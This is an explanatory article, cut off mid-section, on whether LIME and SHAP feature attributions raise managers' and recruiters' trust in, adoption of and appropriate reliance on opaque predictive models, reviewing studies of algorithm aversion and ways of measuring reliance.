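# Do feature attributions make managers and recruiters more willing to use opaque predictive models?

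## What is a feature attribution, and why show one to a manager?

A recruiter opens a candidate's file in a hiring system and sees a score of 80 out of 100 beside a bar chart. One bar shows how much the candidate's work experience added to the score, and a slightly longer one shows how much a test result added. The chart is a feature attribution, a breakdown of how much each input (or "feature") contributed to a model's prediction. A separate method computes this breakdown after the model makes its prediction. A loan officer might see the same kind of chart next to a credit score, or a sales manager next to a forecast.

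People who build and sell such systems often expect the chart not only to inform the recruiter but also to make them more willing to use the score. This expectation is hard to test, because a recruiter can report trusting a model and still ignore it, or follow it as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

The question matters most for opaque models, more often called "black boxes". A person cannot follow how these models turn inputs into a prediction, either because they are too complex or because their owners keep them secret. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, give deep neural networks and random forests as examples. A random forest pools the outputs of many decision trees, sometimes a thousand. An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a formula that adds two points for each year of experience to half the test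 mark. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can reasonably expect users to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight.

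People who can't follow how an opaque model works usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after the model is trained. A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature a number. The two best-known methods for computing attributions are LIME and SHAP. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) describes both as widely used.

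The chart on the recruiter's screen is a local explanation, which covers one prediction, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. Bauer and colleagues note that ordinary regression gives a feature one coefficient for the whole data set, while the weight of the same feature in a LIME chart can change from one person to the next. Commuting distance might hardly matter across a thousand candidates but weigh heavily against one of them. So a recruiter who has read twenty local charts does not necessarily know how the model treats candidates in general. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, a procedure that picks a small and varied set of explained cases so that a user can form a rough picture of the whole model.

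### How LIME works

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to send inputs to the model and read its outputs, without seeing how the model works inside. LIME relies on the fact that a complicated curve looks nearly straight up close. Suppose an opaque model reads the text of a CV and outputs the probability that the candidate will do well. LIME explains one candidate's result in four steps.

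1. It perturbs the case, making several thousand altered copies of the CV, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. It queries the model, running every copy through it and recording the output.
3. It weights each copy by closeness. A copy that lacks two words resembles the original more than one that lacks two hundred, so it counts for more. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
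4. It fits a simple model to the weighted copies, usually a linear formula that predicts the opaque model's output from the presence or absence of a handful of words. The coefficients of that formula become the bars on the chart.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the opaque model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to points closer to the case $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity to keep the chart short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a model has classed as having flu. The chart shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Explaining a prediction from a random forest of a thousand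 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the case.

Someone has to choose the distance measure, the width $\sigma$ and the number of words to show. LIME's inventors also concede that a straight-line formula may fit poorly if the model's predictions curve sharply even close to the case being explained.

### How SHAP works

SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations") is based on the game theory problem of dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

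For the recruiter's candidate, SHAP starts from a baseline of 40, the model's average prediction over all candidates and the best guess when nothing is known about this one. The expected score is 50 if only the candidate's experience is known, 55 if only the test result is known, and 80 if both are known. How much of the 40-point rise belongs to experience depends on which fact is revealed first.

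| Order | Experience adds | Test result adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first, then test | 10 | 30 |
| Test first, then experience | 25 | 15 |
| Mean | 17.5 | 22.5 |

SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders. Experience gets 17.5 points and the test gets 22.5, which add up to the score with the starting 40 (40 + 17.5 + 22.5 = 80). Alone, the two features would add only 10 and 15 points. The other 15 points come from the combination, perhaps because the model rewards experienced candidates who also test well, and SHAP splits them equally between the two features. A recruiter who sees only the bars cannot tell that experience would add 10 points on its own.

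With more features there are more orders to average over. The general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. For two features it is one half each time, which gives the means in the table.

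Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by three properties that an attribution ought to have. The contributions and the baseline should add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature absent from the case should get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution should not fall (consistency). They prove that among methods that express a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME is also such a method, but with its usual weights it can violate consistency or local accuracy, so its contributions and baseline may not add up to the prediction.

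Computing Shapley values exactly takes four expected predictions for two features and more than a million for twenty, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the values from a sample. They also show that LIME's weighted linear regression recovers the Shapley values if one replaces its rule for weighting the altered cases. Most practical versions fill in the unknown features as if all the features were independent, but real features such as age and experience seldom are.

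### What the numbers do not mean

A SHAP bar is a comparison with the average case. Suppose the average candidate has seven years of experience, and the simple formula above adds two points for each year. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the average. A candidate with five years therefore gets $2\times(5-7)=-4$, so the bar is negative even though each year of experience adds points.

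An attribution describes what moved the model's prediction, which may have little to do with what causes people to succeed in a job or repay a loan. Bauer and colleagues imagine a loan officer who sees that a model predicted a default mainly because of the applicant's age and gender. The officer learns what the model relied on, but the attribution is not evidence that being young makes people default, or that this applicant will.

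An attribution can be faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have no connection with religion. 99% of the occurrences of "Posting" happened to be in messages from the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance. Evidence that a model predicts well has to come from outside the attribution, above all from comparing the model's past predictions with what happened.

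### Where the belief in explanations comes from

The belief that explanations win acceptance is older than either method. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies the rules of human specialists) that advised physicians on treating infections. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added its first explanation feature to help with debugging. It was a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. His colleagues realized that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Later versions let users type WHY to trace the reasoning up towards its goal, and HOW to trace it down through its branches.

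By 1977, acceptance had become the leading argument for explanation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) start *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* from the premise that both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. In a 1984 chapter, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members of the team recalled that the need for explanation had "seemed immediately intuitive". They wrote that acceptance and persuasion were "closely linked", and that making a system acceptable meant in part "convincing potential users and managers that its conclusions are reasonable".

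According to the chapter, a survey had since confirmed the intuition. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands of a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice came first, with a mean of 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. However, 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% of a sample of 149 who replied. More importantly, the physicians reported what they thought they would want from a system, without having to decide whether to use one.

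Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was still little empirical evidence that explanations make users more willing to accept an expert system's advice. They had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system, with three types of explanation: a trace of the reasoning steps, an account of the overall strategy, and a justification, which gives the grounds for thinking that a step is sound. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most.

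A laboratory study of twenty auditors is weak evidence for a general claim, and none of the three forms of explanation is a feature attribution. The trace is probably the closest, but a trace in MYCIN printed rules that the program had actually applied, whereas LIME and SHAP summarise the model's behaviour from outside. An attribution also contains no justification. It gives experience 17.5 points without any reason why experience should count. If Ye and Johnson's result carries over to modern models, it favours justification, which the bar chart does not provide.

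Research on explanations then turned to consumers. In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, Wang and Benbasat (2007) proposed using explanations to build shoppers' trust in programs that recommend products. Ribeiro and colleagues later applied the argument to machine learning. They wrote that users who do not trust a model or a prediction "will not use it", and that trust depends on how well people understand the model's behaviour. They distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and offered LIME to help with both.

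In their best-known test, explanations lowered trust. They trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies on twenty photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students said they would trust the classifier in the real world. After seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions, which highlighted the snow, three said so. The number who mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

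The test had no comparison group that simply looked at the pictures twice, and the researchers had made the classifier bad on purpose. Still, the drop is large, and it fits a second test in which crowd workers had to choose between the religion classifier and a cleaned-up version of it. The original scored higher on the held-back messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on the new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). When shown explanations, most workers picked the cleaned-up version. Both tests support using explanations to catch a model that works for the wrong reasons. Neither gives evidence that explanations increase trust in a sound model, which is what a vendor with such a model hopes for.

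Lundberg and Lee made the same qualification when they wrote that interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust", since the appropriate level of trust in a bad model is low.

The claim about business software is often broader. Bauer and colleagues, writing about firms that use predictions in hiring, lending and investment, say that opacity damages trust and reliance, but they contrast their findings with assertions that explanation methods are a "silver bullet" for opaque models. They also cite laws that call for meaningful explanations alongside predictions, including European data protection law and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Vendors of HR software have a commercial interest in the claim that explanations increase adoption, because a client whose recruiters ignore the score has little reason to renew the licence.

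### Algorithm aversion

The obstacle that sellers have in mind is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that the business press advises leaders on how to overcome it, and that companies that sell algorithmic advice, such as the clothing service Stitch Fix, often try hard to present that advice as purely human.

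*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term. An earlier meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour had found algorithms about 10% more accurate than human forecasters on average, which suggested that avoiding them would make forecasts less accurate. In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They used real data on past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, to forecast how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data, and participants were told it was "sophisticated" and the work of "thoughtful analysts".

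The researchers varied what people saw beforehand. One group made fifteen practice forecasts and learned how accurate they had been, another watched the model make fifteen, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten rounds. They earned a dollar for each forecast that fell within five percentiles of the truth.

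People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecasts. Most people who had no information about its performance chose the model. The model forecast better than the humans in all five studies, which included online samples of 410 and 1,036 people, but people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

That last fact weakens the case that explanations will make people willing to use a model. The participants knew which inputs the model used but not how it combined them, so it was equally opaque to every group. Most were put off by seeing the model make mistakes, not by its opacity alone, and an attribution does not correct mistakes. It might make a mistake look excusable, though. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this in discussing an image model that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.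 LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they thought this would raise trust in the model because it showed that the error was reasonable. They were commenting on a single picture and did not measure anyone's trust.

Dietvorst and his co-authors themselves tested one remedy, which was to give people some control over the model's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, in print 2018), 288 people forecast the maths scores of twenty high school students after being told, truthfully, that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, or overrule ten of the twenty. A further group received the forecasts and used them as they liked. People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could alter its output, and their forecasts were more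 accurate as a result. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made surprisingly little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more willing to choose an algorithm again.

A little control made people more willing to choose a model, even with no explanation of how it reached its forecasts. The participants were paid volunteers, not managers. Dietvorst and colleagues cite surveys that suggest professionals are averse to algorithms too. In one, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions. But a psychologist may lack a suitable algorithm or the time to learn one, and a survey of usage can't distinguish those reasons from aversion.

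Aversion is also less general than the business advice implies. Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite tendency, preferring advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, and Bauer and colleagues list several studies that found it in some settings. A manager who already prefers the algorithm's advice does not need a bar chart to be persuaded to use it and, if anything, might need one to keep from relying on it too much.

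*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, lists well-timed transparency as one of several remedies for reluctance to use algorithms, along with added control, a better algorithm and a better interface. In the same issue, Dargnies and colleagues report an online hiring experiment with 754 managers and 744 workers. Making the hiring algorithm more transparent had surprisingly little effect. Telling managers how well their own hiring decisions had turned out raised the share who delegated to the algorithm from 34% to 50%.

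## How do researchers measure trust, adoption and appropriate reliance?

Experiments on explanations report four kinds of outcome. Two of them are stated trust, which Ribeiro and colleagues measured by asking students whether they would trust a classifier, and adoption, which Dargnies and colleagues measured by counting the managers who handed their hiring decisions to an algorithm.

Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Adoption is choosing to use a model at all, or delegating decisions to it. Reliance is following the model's output in a particular case. Appropriate reliance is following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. An explanation may raise one of the four measures without changing another, so the claim that explanations "increase trust" is hard to interpret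 without knowing what the researchers measured.

### Stated trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has twelve statements about automated systems, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all twelve into one score.

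That average treats distrust as the opposite of trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then fill in the questionnaire. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers much better than a single score. A bar chart might make a recruiter less suspicious of a prediction without making them more confident in it, and a single average would not separate these two effects. Scharowski and colleagues also criticise the common practice of using one question or an unvalidated, home-made set, because it makes results hard to compare across studies.

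Even a good questionnaire records only what people say. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the twelve statements strongly predicted whether people intended to use a system. But the participants had only read a short story about the system, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans, and they reported their trust and intentions in the same sitting.

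Stated trust seems less closely linked to behaviour. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following them. But the paper also reports negative correlations within the separate explanation groups, which makes the moderate overall correlation hard to interpret.

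### Adoption

Researchers measure adoption by offering people a model and recording whether they choose to use it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes the trust people report in a questionnaire from the trust they demonstrate when given a real option to use a system. The result is usually a percentage, like the share of managers who delegated in the hiring experiment. Researchers can also charge for the model and record how much of their earnings people will give up to use it.

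Adoption is a single decision that covers many later cases, and in a company someone other than the recruiter often makes it. Recruiters can still ignore every score from software their employer has bought, so adoption can be high among employers even when recruiters hardly rely on the scores.

### Reliance

For decisions with a fixed set of options, such as whether to invite a candidate, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's. It overstates the model's influence because people would have made many of the same decisions without it. To avoid this, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the model's prediction, then measure the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer.

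For numerical forecasts, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a sales manager expects 200 orders, the model predicts 300, and the manager settles on 230. The manager moved 30 orders of the 100 separating the two forecasts, so the weight of advice is $30/100=0.3$. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of advice typically find a mean weight of about 0.3.

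The average weight people give to advice can hide large differences in how they use it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that general practitioners completely ignored an algorithm's advice in 29% of their responses, although the average weight they gave it was 0.54, about halfway between ignoring the advice and adopting it fully.

### When following more is not following better

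None of these measures reflects whether the model was right. To account for that, researchers need cases with known answers, so they can work out separately how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones.

Suppose a model recommends inviting or rejecting each of 100 candidates, and 80 of the recommendations are correct. A recruiter decides on all 100 candidates, once with only the recommendations and once, in a parallel run, with an attribution beside each one. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a correct decision.

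| | Without explanations | With explanations | Following the model blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) | 80 (100%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) | 20 (100%) |
| Agreement with the model | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 76 | 80 |
| Gap between the two percentages | 25 points | 10 points | 0 points |

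Agreement rose from 70 to 88 and the recruiter made six more correct decisions, so the vendor can say that the explanations worked. But the recruiter now catches 4 of the model's 20 mistakes, down from 10, so the explanations did harm if the employer keeps a recruiter in the process to catch those mistakes.

Without explanations, the recruiter overrode the model 30 times and was right in 10 of those cases. With explanations, the recruiter overrode it 12 times and was right in 4. A third of the overrides were right in both conditions, so the recruiter became no better at choosing when to disagree. The number of correct decisions rose because the recruiter disagreed less often and most of the disagreements were mistakes. It would have risen further, to 80, if the recruiter had never overridden the model.

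Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, supply a benchmark for such cases. Suppose a person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and follows a share $A$ of them regardless. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected share of correct decisions is

$$A\,p+(1-A)(1-p)$$

With $p=0.8$, someone who follows a random 70% of the recommendations gets 62% right, and someone who follows a random 88% gets 72.8% right. The recruiter's own judgement therefore added 8 percentage points without explanations (70% against 62%) and only 3.2 with them (76% against 72.8%). Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a person can do better than the model alone only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

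Something similar happened in a real experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations in ordinary language (not attributions) raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

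### Taking the first answer into account

The table does not show what the recruiter would have decided alone. One recruiter could produce the figures in the first column by judging every candidate without looking at the model and happening to agree with it 70 times. Another could start out disagreeing with the model in 46 cases and change their answer in 16 of them. Both would have the same agreement and the same accuracy, but only the second would have relied on the model.

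Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide, show them the model's advice, and let them decide again. They leave out the cases in which the advice merely confirms the first answer and compute two rates from the rest:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

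$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the second recruiter's first answer was wrong in 32 of the 80 cases where the model was right, and they switched to the model's answer in 12 of those. Their relative AI reliance is $12/32$, or 37.5%. If their first answer was right in 14 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong, and they kept it in 10, their relative self-reliance is $10/14$, or 71%. A perfect score is 100% on both measures, and the recruiter who never looked at the model scores 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance.

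Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure with 200 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received a model's advice, and half also saw a LIME attribution, which highlighted the words that had influenced the model. The attributions raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed (71.9% without them, 69.5% with them). Stated trust was also nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would have shown no effect.

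The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance when explanations included examples than when they showed features alone. But people who saw examples were also worse at keeping a right answer when given wrong advice than people who saw no explanation, a trade-off that a single combined score would have hidden.

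Asking people for a first answer before they see the model's prediction changes the task, because a recruiter normally sees the score and the file together. People may also stick to their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept relative AI reliance low in their experiment.

### Current practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. It excluded studies that recorded only agreement, switching or accuracy, so these 22 are among the more careful. Even so, they did not share a common measure. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen overreliance and only eight underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance.

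Papers can also use "overreliance" to cover different cases. Suppose a recruiter and a model independently make the same mistake, and the recruiter sticks to it. The older approach, which uses only the advice and the final decision, counts this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the model's advice didn't change the recruiter's decision. Two papers can therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical behaviour. Formulas also need checking, since the appendix to Raees and Papangelis gives the weight of advice with the numerator and denominator swapped.

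### Five questions to ask about any study

1. Did a comparison group see the same prediction without the explanation? If the comparison group saw no prediction at all, the result mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. A stricter design adds a group that sees a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model.

2. Did anything depend on the decisions? Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fee of €5.83, which is some incentive, though hardly comparable to answering for a bad hire. Preferences expressed for free can be a poor guide. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but that neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when there were incentives attached.

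3. Were the participants professionals or stand-ins? In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers, often working on tasks outside their expertise. This matters most for overriding wrong advice, which takes some knowledge of the subject. The crowd workers who judged hotel reviews were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so they had little to correct the model with. An experienced recruiter might do better, or might be overconfident and do worse.

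4. Was the explanation a real attribution from a real model? Seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI. A mock-up gives the researcher control over what people see, but a bar chart that someone drew by hand to look sensible may be more persuasive than the output of LIME or SHAP on a messy case. Many studies also test other kinds of explanation, such as similar past cases or written reasons, and their results may not carry over to attributions.

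5. How often was the model wrong in the cases people saw? The hotel-review model was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately picked cases so that half of its advice was wrong. Such a choice can reverse a study's conclusion. If the recruiter in the 100-case example followed right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, but the model was right only 50 times, explanations would cut correct decisions from 62.5 to 55. At those rates, they improve accuracy only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

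People may adjust to a model's error rate if they can see it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been always right or always wrong. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who didn't went along with the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Recruiters are usually closer to the second group, since they seldom find out how a candidate they rejected would have done in the job.

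## Do attributions make people say they trust a model, and choose to use it?

People who find an AI system more explainable report trusting it more, but the connection is weak. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found an average correlation of about 0.20, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

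The studies' results vary widely. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. The variance they report implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and almost 0.4, so a company can't rely on the average to predict how its own recruiters would respond.

Only 30 of the 90 studies used methods such as SHAP and LIME. Another 25 used interpretable models, and 20 used visual techniques such as Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks. Atf and Lewis give no separate figure for attributions. They also combine 60 studies that measured trust with questionnaires with 30 that relied on interviews and observation, and don't explain how they derived correlations from the interviews. They call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract, but on the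 scale they use in the paper, a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

A bigger problem is that a correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Someone who likes a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy, whatever explanation came with it. Separating the effect of the explanation from that of liking the system requires an experiment with a comparison group.

### An experiment with SHAP

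Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation matters*, ran such an experiment on a common office task, spotting forged signatures. They recruited staff at a large insurance company, who passed the invitation on to people like themselves. Each participant compared 20 pairs of signatures with the help of a neural network, which gave the right verdict on 16 of them. The control group saw only the verdict. The others also saw SHAP values as colours on the signature, and could adjust the sensitivity of the colouring with a slider. Red pixels counted towards a forgery and green ones towards a genuine signature.

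The colours made no detectable difference to people's stated trust, how useful or easy to use they found the system, or how many signatures they judged correctly. The two groups took different amounts of time, which Hamm and colleagues interpret as the colours saving time for those who saw them.

The SHAP colours hardly affected whether people felt they had received an explanation, which surprised Hamm and colleagues. On a scale of perceived explainability, the group with SHAP averaged 4.58 out of 7 and the control group 4.24, a difference well within chance. The groups differed on only one question, which asked whether the system had made its reasoning process clear (4.65 against 3.74). The researchers used this question alone in the rest of their analysis. They argue that it was the only one about individual predictions, while the others were about the system as a whole. That is a sensible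 reason, but they chose the question after seeing the results, so the difference is weaker evidence than it appears.

Across both groups, people who rated the reasoning as clearer also reported considerably more trust. Atf and Lewis found the same kind of correlation, but in this experiment it appeared even though adding an explanation had no detectable effect on trust. People who reported more enjoyment also rated the reasoning as clearer, and enjoyment predicted clarity ratings slightly better than seeing the SHAP colours did. General goodwill towards the system could by itself produce a correlation between clarity and trust.

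The experiment is too small to settle whether SHAP affects trust. Hamm and colleagues started with 106 people but dropped 27 of the 67 in the SHAP group because they had used the slider five times or fewer. Those who remained in that group were unusually interested in the explanation, which should have favoured SHAP. But only 79 people were left across both groups, and reliably detecting a medium-sized difference normally takes about 64 in each. The exclusions also show that four in ten of the people given an adjustable explanation barely used its controls.

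### What people say they want

People say they want AI systems to be explainable. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated how important it was that various AI systems be "explainable", meaning that someone could explain the system's decisions in non-technical terms. In samples representative of each country, the average rating was about 3.7 on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important" and 5 "extremely important". People gave higher ratings when the stakes were high and when the system allocated something scarce, such as jobs or medical care. They rated explainability as only slightly less important for a model that was right 90% of the time than for one that was right 60% of the time.

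The answers changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. Nussberger and colleagues gave them a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable system to a completely explainable but inaccurate one. On average people leaned towards accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high, which is also when they had said explanations mattered most. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the stakes had a very small effect, but people still leaned towards accuracy overall.

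The instructions may have encouraged participants to favor accuracy, because they defined an accurate system as one that makes fewer mistakes. The participants were also members of the public who rated imaginary systems. Nussberger and colleagues measured attitudes rather than choices because, they argued, people rarely get to choose between more and less interpretable systems yet. Still, the result suggests that a buyer who has to choose between a more understandable model and a more accurate one may well choose the accurate one. Attributions appeal to vendors partly because adding a chart to an accurate but opaque model seems to avoid this trade-off.

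Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, compared what people want with what they do. They asked 450 undergraduates in an operations management class whether they would like advice from an algorithm on a managerial task, and whether they would like to know how the algorithm worked. About 94% wanted the advice and 95% the explanation.

Students in the same class then played fifteen rounds of a stock-keeping task, in which they had to choose spare parts without exceeding a weight limit. In each round, an algorithm recommended a selection by ranking the parts by value per unit of weight and taking them from the top of the list until it reached the limit. This rule gave the best possible answer in all fifteen rounds. Students who received an explanation of the rule followed the advice less often than those who received none.

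Nearly everyone asked for an explanation, but getting one made them less willing to follow excellent advice. The researchers ran the experiment because of a spare-parts tool they had built for a manufacturer. The manufacturer had made the tool's method transparent because it expected its planners to follow the tool more closely. The planners said they liked the transparency, but nobody knew whether it had changed what they did.

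### When an explanation disappoints

People are less impressed by an algorithm once they know it is just a sorting rule. The same team had found something similar with a forecasting task. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues explained a simple but optimal algorithm to only some participants. The explanation helped people understand the algorithm, but it also made them value the advice less, use it less and forecast worse.

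Haubitz and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether simplicity was the cause. Participants saw ten periods of past demand for each of ten products and forecast demand in the next period. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some people were given no explanation of where it came from, some an explanation of a simple algorithm, and others an explanation of a complex algorithm that produces the same forecasts. Compared with people who were given no explanation, those told about the simple algorithm used the advice less, and those told about the complex one used it more.

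Haubitz and colleagues had predicted this based on what people expect an algorithm to be. In an earlier survey of 226 people by Logg and colleagues, 42% described an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations and only 14% as a single formula. Someone who expects a set of equations and finds a single formula may conclude that the advice isn't worth much, although simple formulas often forecast better than people.

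*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, draws on several experiments and has a different emphasis. Whether people thought the algorithm's complexity suited the task mattered more than the algorithm itself. People who thought it too simple gave its advice much less weight. Those who thought it too complex discounted its advice only a little, even though they presumably understood it less well. This counts against the view that people reject models because they can't follow them.

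These explanations described how an algorithm works in general, so none of them was a feature attribution. The results may still carry over in one respect, because a LIME chart could make a complex model look too simple. The chart reduces a model with hundreds of inputs to a handful of bars, and a recruiter who sees the same few bars for every candidate might decide that the software is only an expensive points formula. The experiments with spare parts and forecasts do not test this.

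### Handing over the hiring decision

In those experiments, people could see the advice and choose how much of it to follow. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) instead tested full delegation in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*.

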